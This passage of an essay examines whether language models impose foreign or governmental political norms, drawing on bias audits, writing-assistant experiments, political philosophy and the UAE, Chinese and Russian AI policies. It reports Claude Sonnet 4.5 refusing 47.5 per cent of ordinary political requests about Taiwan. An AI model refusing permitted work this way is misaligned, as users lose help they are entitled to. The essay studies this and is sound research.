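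Taiwan is the hardest case for a legal explanation. People there can criticise the president freely, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other permissive places. (Six other rows in that breakdown seem to carry the wrong model's name, since they don't match the rates given elsewhere in the report, but the Claude rows do match.) Beijing would have no reason to protect President Lai Ching-te from a flyer that criticises him. Wariness of anything to do with China explains the refusals better, and that could easily come from an American company's safety training. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* warns that models could be exporting the speech norms of repressive governments, which describes the effect on the person in Brisbane well enough, though the norm itself may have come from California.

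A single default can combine a liberal judgement about a government with advice that suits that government. When models gave the opinions the Board asked for, they more often told users to support the governments in the permissive places, and often mentioned democratic values or civic duty. But they were also more likely to say there was no good reason to protest against the restrictive governments. Their reasoning mentioned risk in 57 per cent of those answers, compared with 12 per cent for the permissive places. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government, usually because of human rights, but it also advised against protests in all five restrictive places.

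### The middle of Swedish politics

In Sweden the default may be foreign in origin but still fit local politics. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models in Swedish a few weeks before the September election. They took most of their 107 issues from the online questionnaires that Swedish voters use to find the party closest to them, such as whether to adopt the euro or bring in a wealth tax. They combined each issue with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, essays and social media posts, and three framings:

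107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 for all six

Another model rated each text from +2 (wholly for the proposal) to −2 (wholly against it). For the prompts with no stated direction, the researchers averaged the ratings by issue and compared them with the eight parliamentary parties' positions. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, though none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma interprets the results to mean that the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics.

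This is weaker evidence than it looks. In the questionnaires, each party scored −2, −1, 1 or 2 on every issue, never 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, and would be exactly 1.5 away from any party with strong views on half of the issues, whatever those views were. The distances in the study run from 1.45 to 1.92. GPT is in the middle largely because it wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the issues.

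The other models may instead be in the centre because they tend to argue for whatever proposal they get. No model wrote mostly against a proposal on any of the 107 issues. Excluding Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a repeal that the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats strongly support. Few Swedes would favour both. A model that agrees with left-wing and right-wing proposals alike will end up in the centre. Some of the supposedly undirected prompts also invite agreement, such as one for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". The researchers also haven't finished checking the ratings against human ones.

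Still, the comparison with America is instructive. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a similar study there in which all the models leaned towards the Democrats, and they point out that Sweden is generally the more left-leaning country. The same leaning could look partisan in Ohio and unremarkable in Gothenburg. A Swede could then reasonably call the default foreign-made, but she would have trouble showing that it pushes her towards foreign politics. (The prompts did supply the Swedish issues, so the study can't show which institutions the models would have assumed without them.)

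Grok was the exception. It scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, where the other models averaged about zero, and its answers opposed a third legal gender. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links this to Elon Musk's stated wish for the model to be more in line with his own views. But several Swedish parties, including the prime minister's Moderates, hold the same positions. If Johansson is right, Grok's positions came from its American owner and coincidentally match one side of a Swedish debate.

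### Models built on Chinese weights

A country that doesn't want to depend on American models can build a regional one, usually by further training a model that someone else has published. More and more of these base models are Chinese. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built versions of its Southeast Asian model SEA-LION on Alibaba's Qwen and on Google's Gemma. In Thailand, the company SCB 10X built versions of its Typhoon 2 model on Qwen and on Meta's Llama. Although these models are adapted, whatever the further training doesn't change still comes from the base model.

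Chinese base models do bring a pro-China slant with them. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1's answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 per cent of their questions, in both Chinese and English. Their *Model Audit* found that switching the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro from English to Chinese makes little difference because its English answers are already so favourable. Their *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares models within one language, puts V4 Pro's odds of giving the more pro-China answer at about 40 times the average model's, so it would give the more pro-China answer in roughly 98 per cent of comparisons with an average model. In the Oversight Board's test, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers to questions about China's authorities sided with the authorities.

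Qwen matters more for regional models. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* describes a NewsGuard audit in which five Chinese models, including Qwen, repeated or failed to correct pro-China falsehoods 60 per cent of the time. The audit used only ten false claims, all from Chinese state-affiliated media, so it doesn't show how Qwen handles politics in general. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) says Chinese models are spreading partly because they are cheaper than American ones but still highly capable.

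None of these tests examined a regional model built on a Chinese one, so it is uncertain how much carries over from the base model. Training a model on Thai news and conversations is unlikely to change its answers about Taiwan much. But when Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news, the effect was strongest in languages that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese, so it may be fairly weak in Thai. Someone could test this by asking the Qwen and Gemma versions of SEA-LION the same questions about the South China Sea.

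The political content these models import also seems narrow, since the Chinese-built models in Wang and Suresh's audit mostly defaulted to American institutions when they had to give one answer in English. A Thai user of a Qwen-based model might therefore get Beijing's account of a maritime dispute and then American-sounding advice about her rights at work.

### Rewording the premise

The word "outside" is too simple for these cases. The premise would be more accurate like this:

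2. An unadapted model's norms come mainly from whoever dominates the text it learned from on a subject, especially in the language of the prompt, and from whatever the developer's later training changed. These people may live abroad, or they may run the user's own country.

For New Zealanders, this is much the same as Zaghouani's version, because Americans and Britons write far more English than they do. For Turkmens asking about their president, it identifies their own government as the source of the norms. A Tunisian writing in Arabic presumably gets answers that draw on a good deal of text from Egypt and the Gulf, which is foreign to her but not Western.

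Developers must be part of the explanation because language can't explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro praises China's political system in English, or why Grok differs from other models in Swedish. Similarly, Loaiza (2025) found that five of six models rated press freedom in their home countries more favorably than their other ratings would predict.

Whether the norms are foreign also depends on the topic. Vicario and colleagues' model stayed fairly Western on divorce whatever the language, while answers about governments follow the local press more closely. Someone in Hanoi might get foreign norms when she asks about her marriage, but her own government's norms when she asks about the Communist Party.

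With this wording, the complaint against the default can no longer be that its norms are foreign. If the only problem were that the norms came from abroad, adding more local text would fix it. Adding text from Chinese newspapers to Llama 2 made the model more local in that sense, and it stopped calling China an autocracy. A Turkmen who objects to the default's flattering picture of her president needs a different complaint, perhaps that she had no say in it and can't see where it came from.

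## When carrying norms amounts to imposing them

A Turkmen who complains that someone has imposed a model's norms on her is objecting to how other people treat her. Whether the norms came from Ashgabat or California hardly matters to her complaint. Zaghouani's third premise extends this complaint to everyone who lives with an unadapted model, which is a stronger claim than saying the model has norms that came from elsewhere.

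A model carries a norm if its answers keep relying on it, even if nobody reads them. It influences people if they write, think or decide differently because of those answers. Imposing a norm means applying it to people who didn't choose it and can't easily avoid or contest it. Influence often occurs without imposition, and imposition without influence. A well-argued book can change a reader's politics without imposing anything on him. A clerk who files a land claim under "consultation feedback" imposes a category on the claimant, even if the claimant's opinions don't change.

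Zaghouani seems to worry mainly about cases like the clerk's, since he writes that bias can shape whose political speech counts as legitimate and which communities moderators flag most. But he doesn't explain when using a model amounts to imposing its norms.

### Pettit, Young and four conditions

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defined domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices, whether or not that capacity is used. A slave whose kind master never gives him an order is still unfree, because he does as he likes only for as long as the master lets him. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to take account of the interests and opinions of the people under it. New Zealand's ministry wrote a fairly generous prompt for sorting submissions, but it could have written a mean one and nobody outside would have known. On Pettit's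 view, a right to see and challenge the prompt might solve this problem, but a kinder prompt doesn't.

Pettit also held that interference can't happen by accident, and much of a default's slant arose that way. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the American political theorist Iris Marion Young described a form of oppression that doesn't require intent. In what she called cultural imperialism, a dominant group's experience becomes the standard for everyone, often without the group noticing, and other people appear as deviant or don't appear at all. Her description fits a model that writes "court" because 900 documents about courts outweighed 100 about elders. But it would also fit most Hollywood films, and it doesn't identify who should address the problem.

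Four conditions combine Young's point about unnoticed standards with Pettit's attention to power:

1. Unequal power: whoever deploys the model has power over the people it affects that they don't have in return.
2. No practical alternative: those people can't get what they need another way, except at a high cost.
3. No usable notice: nobody has told them which norms the model applies, early and clearly enough for them to object.
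4. A real effect: the model changes what they say or what they can do.

Imposition requires unequal power, since otherwise ordinary persuasion would count. If an American keeps describing Senegalese politics in American terms, his Senegalese friend can tell him he is wrong, and he has no power to punish her for it. Having an alternative rules out imposition only if the alternative is practical, because nearly everyone has one on paper. For example, a pensioner could avoid an online form by travelling 200 kilometres to an office.

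Notice is easier to dispute, since parliaments announce taxes in advance and still impose them, but I think it matters only to the extent that people can act on it. They can argue about a published tax, appeal against their bill and vote out the party responsible, but they can't do any of this about a rule they don't know exists. An authority that announces a compulsory norm and refuses to hear objections still imposes it.

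Pettit might object to requiring a real effect, because he thought unused power was bad enough. That is a good reason to call unused power domination, but "imposition" is more useful if we keep it for cases where the norm affects someone. In that sense, a model that writes summaries no official reads does not impose its norms.

### What happens to people's writing

Experiments can test the last condition. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online. Each participant wrote three short texts in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a fourth asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 Indians and 29 Americans, chosen at random, got suggestions from GPT-4o that they could accept with the tab key. Nobody had told the model to favour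 Western culture, but its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 is the maximum. The change was larger when only the Indians had help (an effect size of 0.22) than when only the Americans did (0.12), so the Indians' writing seems to have changed more. A simple program identified the writer's country correctly 90.6 per cent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 per cent with them. For the leave emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, which is hardly better than always answering "Indian", since 55 per cent of the assisted writers were Indian.

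Indians writing about Diwali on their own described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while AI-assisted essays focused more on family gatherings, sweets and gifts.

The similarity test makes the result look firmer than it is because it counts 2,784 pairs of unassisted texts as separate observations, although only 53 people wrote them. Text length is a smaller concern. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, warn that similarity scores of this kind can mostly reflect text length, but they judge one-off comparisons made with commercial text encoders, such as this one, to be at low risk, and the essays were of similar length.

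The closest thing to a replication so far is a study of workplace emails, *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026). In it, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language, one alone and two with a ready-made AI draft. One draft was direct, and the other was full of apologies and hedges. With the direct draft, the Japanese used 3.70 fewer markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words than when writing alone, and with the apologetic draft, the Americans used 4.90 more. Drafts in the style of the writer's own country changed the count by about half a marker at most.

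Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts are more disruptive. This is true of the finished emails, but it doesn't mean that a foreign style sways people more easily. Between 87 and 95 per cent of the words in the emails came from the drafts, and people who send a draft almost untouched will depart most from their own style when the draft differs most from it. The researchers also chose the drafts for maximum contrast, so they don't represent a model's default. All three models used to write the drafts were more apologetic when prompted in Japanese.

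Unlike the previous two experiments, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) involved politics. In it, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals, then edited AI versions until these reflected their views. They changed only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs. About 10,000 readers, who didn't know which paragraphs were which, rated the assisted writers as more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme (by 4.5), but also friendlier and less angry. How much doubt or anger a person may show is part of a community's discourse norms, so this is unusually direct evidence that a model can change those norms, though it doesn't show that the new manner is foreign to Britain.

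### What happens to people's opinions

Models with a deliberate bias can move political decisions quite a lot. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans played a mayor dividing a budget. Each participant discussed the budget with GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, which had secret instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats took an average of 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points.

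An unadapted model has no such instructions, and its effect appears to be smaller. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968, then answered questions about related issues. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia's summaries, 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries, and 3.67 after summaries that the researchers had deliberately made liberal. Compared with Wikipedia's summaries, the default moved opinion about half as far as the deliberate slant, though neither moved it much. Wikipedia may have a slant of its own, so the study can't show which readers ended up nearer the middle.

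Influence can also be good for people. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, most about policy proposals and the rest about travel. They compared the changes in opinion with those from earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, talk in small groups and question experts. The two sets of changes were positively correlated, so the models seem to have moved people in roughly the direction that informed discussion does, although unlike the polls, the models didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. This is evidence against treating all influence as harm. But using deliberative polls as the standard assumes a norm about how citizens should reach decisions, close to the idea of deliberation that Zaghouani distinguishes from shura, and someone who rejects that norm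 has little reason to accept the test.

Telling people about a model's bias often doesn't help much. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' opinions moved towards biased autocomplete suggestions even when the researchers had warned them. In a follow-up with 669 other writers, Röttger and colleagues showed some of them notices about how AI tends to change a text, for instance by making opinions seem more extreme. Whichever notice they saw, these writers edited and preferred the AI versions about as often as those who saw none. But *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people were harder to persuade when they thought the model was politically biased. Some of them had read that it favoured the opposing party, which is a stronger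 reason to distrust a model than a general tendency to exaggerate.

### A textbook, a chatbot, a portal and a sermon

Suppose an education ministry buys a foreign civics textbook. Pupils can't refuse it and have to pass an exam on it, so the power is unequal, they have no practical alternative, and the book has a real effect on them. But anyone can read the whole book. A teacher can read the chapter on the parliamentary opposition in advance and tell the class that their own parliament works differently, and parents can complain about a particular page. Whether the ministry imposes the book's norms depends on whether those complaints can lead to changes.

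A woman in Jakarta who asks a chatbot for family advice is in a better position. The company controls the product but has hardly any power over her, and she can ask her sister instead. She may find it harder to switch to a chatbot with other norms, since Hewitt and colleagues found no overall difference in how six models affected opinions, and the three models that Röttger and colleagues tested distorted people's writing in much the same way. Even so, the chatbot only influences her, and calling that imposition is an exaggeration.

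A compulsory portal, by contrast, could meet all four conditions. Suppose a government accepts complaints about land only through a website, where a model reduces each complaint to an unpublished category and a two-line summary, and officials see nothing else. A claimant asserts her people's authority over the land and appears in the file as a "stakeholder". The New Zealand consultation came fairly close to meeting the conditions, and the ministry released its prompts too late for submitters to object. But staff checked some of the labels, read hundreds of submissions in full and could go back to the rest. Submissions were also so heavily against the bill that a few mistakes couldn't have changed the overall picture.

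Zaghouani lists sermons among the kinds of political speech that models put in the wrong category, because the models treat something like a parliamentary debate or a news article as the standard form. Suppose a preacher posts a sermon about sacrifice and the punishment awaiting tyrants, a moderation model labels it extremism, and the platform deletes it and suspends his account. His congregation uses that platform, so he would lose most of his audience by moving elsewhere. He learns that he broke a rule, but not that the system treats religious condemnation of a ruler as a threat. The deletion also prevents anyone from hearing the sermon.

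The system would be imposing a norm only if it regularly treated sermons as suspect, so one mistaken deletion wouldn't be enough. Establishing that pattern would require comparing error rates between groups. Letting the preacher appeal to a person who knows what sermons sound like would resolve much of the complaint, provided he got his account back while the sermon still mattered.

### Tomlinson's objection

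Critics of American television and comics made similar accusations long before chatbots. In *Cultural Imperialism* (1991), John Tomlinson objected that these critics found values in the product and assumed that audiences had absorbed them. He drew on research by Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz, who showed the American soap opera *Dallas* to groups in Israel. In one episode, a woman leaves her husband and takes their baby to the house of her former lover and his father. An Arab group agreed that she had gone home to her own father, changing the story into one that made more sense to them.

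The same objection applies to audits of models' values, because they examine the product rather than how people respond to it. An Indonesian may laugh at a chatbot that advises him to cut off his relatives. Indian writers in the autocomplete experiment never ended up writing about the first celebrity the model suggested, who was nearly always Western. But those who wrote about Diwali lost some of the detail, so people can reject an obviously foreign suggestion and still pick up the model's way of writing.

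Tomlinson's argument works only when people are the audience. In the portal and the moderation system, the model interprets text that citizens supply. The preacher's freedom to reinterpret foreign television gives him no control over how a model interprets his words. Writing assistants fall in between, because the user can reject a suggestion but the email's recipient sees only the result.

### Is failing to adapt an omission?

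A developer might say that it has done nothing to people in Thailand or Senegal and has only failed to make a local version. This defence relies on the common view that doing harm is worse than letting it happen. The philosopher James Rachels attacked that view in "Active and Passive Euthanasia" (1975) by describing two men, each of whom will inherit money if his young cousin dies. The first man drowns his cousin in the bath. The second plans to do the same, but his cousin slips and hits his head, and the man watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first. In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that a distinction can matter in some cases even if it doesn't matter in a particular pair.

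A ministry that deploys an unadapted model is responsible even without Rachels's argument, because deploying is an act. Similarly, a shop that sells heaters wired for another country's voltage has acted by selling them, even though it also failed to rewire them. Developers' positions vary more. A company that sells subscriptions in Thailand is like the shop, but a company that published its model's weights, which someone in Dakar then downloaded, can more plausibly say that it only failed to adapt the model.

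What a ministry knows about its model matters more than how the model is labelled. Pettit did not count accidents as interference, but he did count conduct for which one could sensibly accuse someone of negligence. He also accepted that a pharmacist who refuses for no good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine interferes with the customer. A ministry that has never tested its model on sermons or Treaty claims could be negligent. One that has tested it, found that it misreads them and kept using it has chosen to subject people to those misreadings, even if it would have preferred a better model.

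The ministry has to know about the problem in its own system, though. An official who has read that models generally lean Western has a reason to check hers, but she doesn't yet know that it misfiles hapū submissions. Once she knows, the difference between acts and omissions still affects what she owes people. A bystander can sometimes excuse an omission because of the burden of helping. A ministry can't rely on the burden of adapting the model in the same way, because it could also stop using the model for that job.

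### People choose these tools and gain from them

The strongest reply is that most people who use language models want to, so telling them that a model is imposing on them sounds patronising. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. In a later experiment, readers who could share a real 20 pence with a writer gave about 1.5 pence more to assisted writers. Indians in the autocomplete experiment finished each text 35 per cent faster with suggestions.

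People can also decline a model's help. In the email experiment, 50 of 139 American participants didn't ask for a draft both times, compared with 3 of 89 Japanese participants. One American wanted to write "from how I really felt".

This reply mostly succeeds for tools that people choose, but it is weaker because choosing a tool doesn't mean choosing its norms. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study disliked the idea of seeming more extreme but kept accepting text that made them seem so. Some did so even after a warning, which suggests they thought the clearer prose was worth that effect. Agarwal and colleagues point out that Chrome and Edge turn on writing suggestions by default, and that people can't instruct the model behind such a feature as they can a chatbot. People who have never looked for the setting have made little choice about using the feature.

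Individual choices can also add up to something nobody wanted, such as petitions from Chennai and Chicago that sound alike. That would be a loss, but it isn't imposition if everyone who signed was free to write differently. Similarly, languages sometimes die out because parents, for good reasons, bring up their children in a more useful one.

The reply doesn't work when one person adopts the tool and another has to live with the result. New Zealand's ministry chose its model and avoided reading most of the submissions, but the people who wrote them didn't choose the model and saved no time by its use.

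## Who decides what the local norms are

The main reply to Zaghouani is that if New Zealand's ministry stopped sorting letters by foreign norms, somebody would have to say which norms to use instead. To adapt a model "to Senegal" or "to Thailand", an official, a lawyer, a pollster or an engineer has to write the prompt, and they probably wouldn't write the same one.

### Should Emiratis elect their parliament?

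The United Arab Emirates' Federal National Council has 40 members and a mostly advisory role. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of the members and decide which citizens may vote for the other half. In March 2011, 133 Emiratis petitioned the president to let all citizens elect the council and to give it the power to pass laws. The following month, police arrested one of the signatories, the engineer Ahmed Mansoor.

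Suppose an Emirati student asks a chatbot whether the petitioners were right. The table gives invented answers from six versions of the same model, each following a different idea of the local norm.

| Whose norm | What the model might answer |
|---|---|
| The government's | The rulers consult citizens and are widening participation gradually, which suits the country better than party politics |
| The law's | A summary of the constitution, then a refusal to judge the petition, because a 2021 law punishes people who damage the state's reputation online |
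| The majority's | Whatever most people tell a survey |
| An expert's | How the *majlis* works (a gathering where citizens bring requests to a ruler), and how it relates to shura |
| A minority's | The petitioners' own case for elections |
| The user's | An essay for whichever side she prefers |

The instruction to "follow local law" can be interpreted in more than one way. The constitution lets each emirate decide how to choose its council members, so all of them could be elected without amending it, but giving the council the power to pass laws would require an amendment. The 2021 law makes it risky to argue for either change too sharply. An engineer could truthfully say that a model follows the law whether it explains the constitution or enforces the 2021 law.

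Majority opinion is hard to use as the standard in the United Arab Emirates, even if it sounds more democratic, because roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners. A survey of all residents would mostly record the views of Indians, Pakistanis and other migrants, while a survey of citizens would leave out most of the people who live under the country's laws. Emiratis may also hesitate to tell a stranger that their rulers should share power. A survey in New Zealand would have neither problem, but most respondents would not be Māori, which matters if the question is about tino rangatiratanga.

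An anthropologist could stop the model from treating the majlis as a kind of lobbying, much as Schaffer's fieldwork could stop it from misreading the villager who complained about demokaraasi. But she has no special authority on whether the majlis is enough and the petitioners should have been content with it. "Who decides?" is therefore a much stronger objection to a model that takes sides according to local norms than to one that only recognises them. It still applies somewhat to the second, because defining a disputed word like "democracy" can favour one side.

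Consulting minorities corrects for some of this if they have real influence. Zaghouani warns against "tokenistic consultation", in which an organisation involves a community to look legitimate but gives it no control. Minorities also disagree among themselves, so somebody has to choose whom to invite.

Letting the user decide works well for the student, who is the only person reading the answer, but it doesn't help the people whose letters a ministry sorts.

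If nobody else decides what the local norms are, the developer does. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey only instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society. That worry is sensible, but choosing whose account of Emirati norms to accept is also a moral judgement, and OpenAI may have had to make that choice this year.

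### OpenAI and G42

In February 2026, OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) on the news site Semafor. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser.

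OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the version was for the government's own use, would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect, and might restrict some content. OpenAI would make it by post-training an existing model, since training a new one would cost too much. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would still offer the global ChatGPT in the country, withholding what Emirati law prohibits and telling users when it did so.

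The claim about the monarchy's line comes from one unnamed person and describes what the customer wanted, which may not be what OpenAI agreed to. The same day, the company published a policy, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), under which localisation may change a model's tone but not the substance of the facts. (That promise covers products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, and a version for government staff may not count as one.)

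*Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (Gulf News, 2026), a state news agency report, describes four agreements signed in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, present. One brings OpenAI's models into the national oil company and another into Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund. The third is a project to put government rules into a form that AI systems can read, so that a model can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Officials make the final decisions. A pilot is already running on food imports, and the computing happens in data centres inside the UAE, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). The fourth is a five-year agreement on using OpenAI's models in government, businesses and schools.

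None of these accounts mentions a version of ChatGPT that reflects the monarchy's politics, and there seems to be no public report that OpenAI has launched or dropped it. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), a senior Abu Dhabi official dates the government's partnership with OpenAI to early 2026. The project that Semafor described may therefore have become the permit system, although a system that checks food imports has little need for political positions.

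The permit system is also much easier to challenge than a political line would be. It links each assessment to the rule behind it, so an importer whose cheese fails could, in principle, look up the regulation and dispute it. The student asking about the 2011 petition would have nothing to look up if the model had learned its answer from unpublished examples. If such a model reached schools under the five-year agreement, it would resemble the compulsory civics textbook, except that parents couldn't read its answers in advance.

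OpenAI also has financial reasons to accept the government's account of Emirati norms. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking more money from Middle East investors when it signed the November agreements. The 133 petitioners had no comparable funding to offer. The UAE was the first partner in a programme that OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls "rooted in democratic values", but Freedom House and Human Rights Watch rank the country among the worst in the world for political rights, according to MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI's “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism*.

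Zaghouani wouldn't defend a model like this, since he writes that even technically sophisticated adaptation may not produce trustworthy results where people lack meaningful oversight or ways to appeal. But the choice he presents, between documented adaptation and an implicit default, leaves out models that are deliberately adapted without documentation, like the one Semafor described. The public knows about the project's political side only because somebody talked to a reporter.

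### Lists of values in China and Russia

China and Russia publish the values that models should follow. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required services offered to the public to uphold core socialist values. The official list has twelve values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness.

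Most of these could appear in a Swedish party's manifesto, and they give an engineer little guidance on what the model should answer. A more practical 2024 technical standard asked developers to write at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it shouldn't, and to make it refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and at most 5 per cent of the second. The second group had to include questions about China's political system and history, so a developer couldn't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether. Because developers wrote the questions themselves, the local norms were in practice partly their guesses about what officials would accept, which the public couldn't check.

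Russia has a newer law, which parliament passed in July 2026 and Vladimir Putin signed on 26 July. It applies to models with at least a billion parameters and creates two official categories, according to a September analysis by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life and be fully reproducible. A "national" model may use foreign components with open licences, so some of its norms could come from a Chinese base model, as with the Thai models built on Qwen. Both kinds must pass a government check against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

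The government will also list the sectors where organisations may use only these models, as the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* explains. The law's main provisions took effect in September, but the power to list sectors starts in March 2027, according to the timetable in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, by the law firm Lidings. It is therefore still unclear how strictly officials will judge a model's values.

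The Russian list is as broad as the Chinese one. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* reports that the draft law named "life, dignity, human rights and freedoms" alongside patriotism and "service to the Fatherland and responsibility for its fate". Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) finds a similar mixture of principles, including respect for human free will, in the version that parliament passed. Suppose a Russian asks a sovereign model whether it would be wrong to refuse to fight in Ukraine. Freedom and service to the Fatherland suggest different answers, and the list doesn't rank them, so the officials who run the check will effectively decide.

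Russian officials defend their policy with an argument much like Zaghouani's. Putin has contrasted AI that understands Russia's "cultural codes" with "foreign algorithms built on alien values", according to the Kremlin transcript quoted in *Russia bets on sovereign AI to guard culture from Western digital influence*, by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. Sergei Glazyev, who heads the joint union body of Russia and Belarus, warns that American and Chinese models leave young people open to manipulation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus to Develop AI Rooted in 'Traditional Values'* (2025).

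Some analysts think the stated concern for culture hides other aims. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the values requirement to a military doctrine that has treated the formation of values as a security battlefield since at least 2014. Asmolov (2026), in *The rise of AI sovereignty*, connects AI sovereignty with "reflexive control", a Soviet military term for getting opponents to choose what one wants by shaping how they see their situation. These analyses may well be right about the Kremlin's motives, but those motives don't change the audits' finding that models' values lean Western. Nor does that finding show that the Kremlin's list reflects what Russians value.

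Russia also wants to sell this kind of adaptation abroad. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia says its AI lacks the brains but excels at traditional values*, Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at Sberbank, said there was strong demand from the Global South for help configuring the bank's GigaChat model not to produce what a given country considers undesirable. Here "country" presumably means its government.

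### What people endorse and what they think others expect

The alternative to an official list is to ask people. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals* (Yao, Hwang et al., October 2026) presents Re3Culture, a dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The researchers recruited more than 150 people in each country who had a sustained connection to it, and sought a spread of ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups.

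Participants filled in two standard values questionnaires. They then chose situations they considered realistic, important in their culture and distinctive of it, ranked the values that mattered in each, and wrote a response. They did this from their own perspective and, separately, according to what they believed their community broadly expected, even where they disagreed.

On one questionnaire measuring ten basic values, such as conformity and self-direction, the average difference between demographic groups within a society was 0.306, about 86 per cent of the average difference between societies (0.354). A model adapted to "Korean values" could therefore suit some Koreans little better than a model adapted to Japanese values.

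The comparison probably makes countries look less important than they are. The four societies are all Asian, and three share a Confucian history, so adding Nigeria or Sweden would presumably widen the gap between societies. Averages for small groups are also noisier, which inflates the differences within a country. Noise doesn't fully explain those differences, though, because demographic groups differed from their country's full sample more than random subsets did.

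People's general values also poorly predicted their priorities in particular cases. Yao and colleagues used each person's questionnaire to predict which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On average, people ranked conformity above self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice, but self-direction well above conformity in questions about their own life choices. A language model translated people's rankings into the questionnaire's categories, which may have lowered the measured accuracy. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to adapt a model with a short list of national values, whether the list comes from a ministry or a survey.

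People's own values also differed from what they thought their community expected, though the two were similar. Yao and colleagues suggest that people judge a community mainly by its most visible norms and can be slow to notice when opinions change. In an experiment for *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Most privately thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most also underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the real figure, those men were more likely than the others to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

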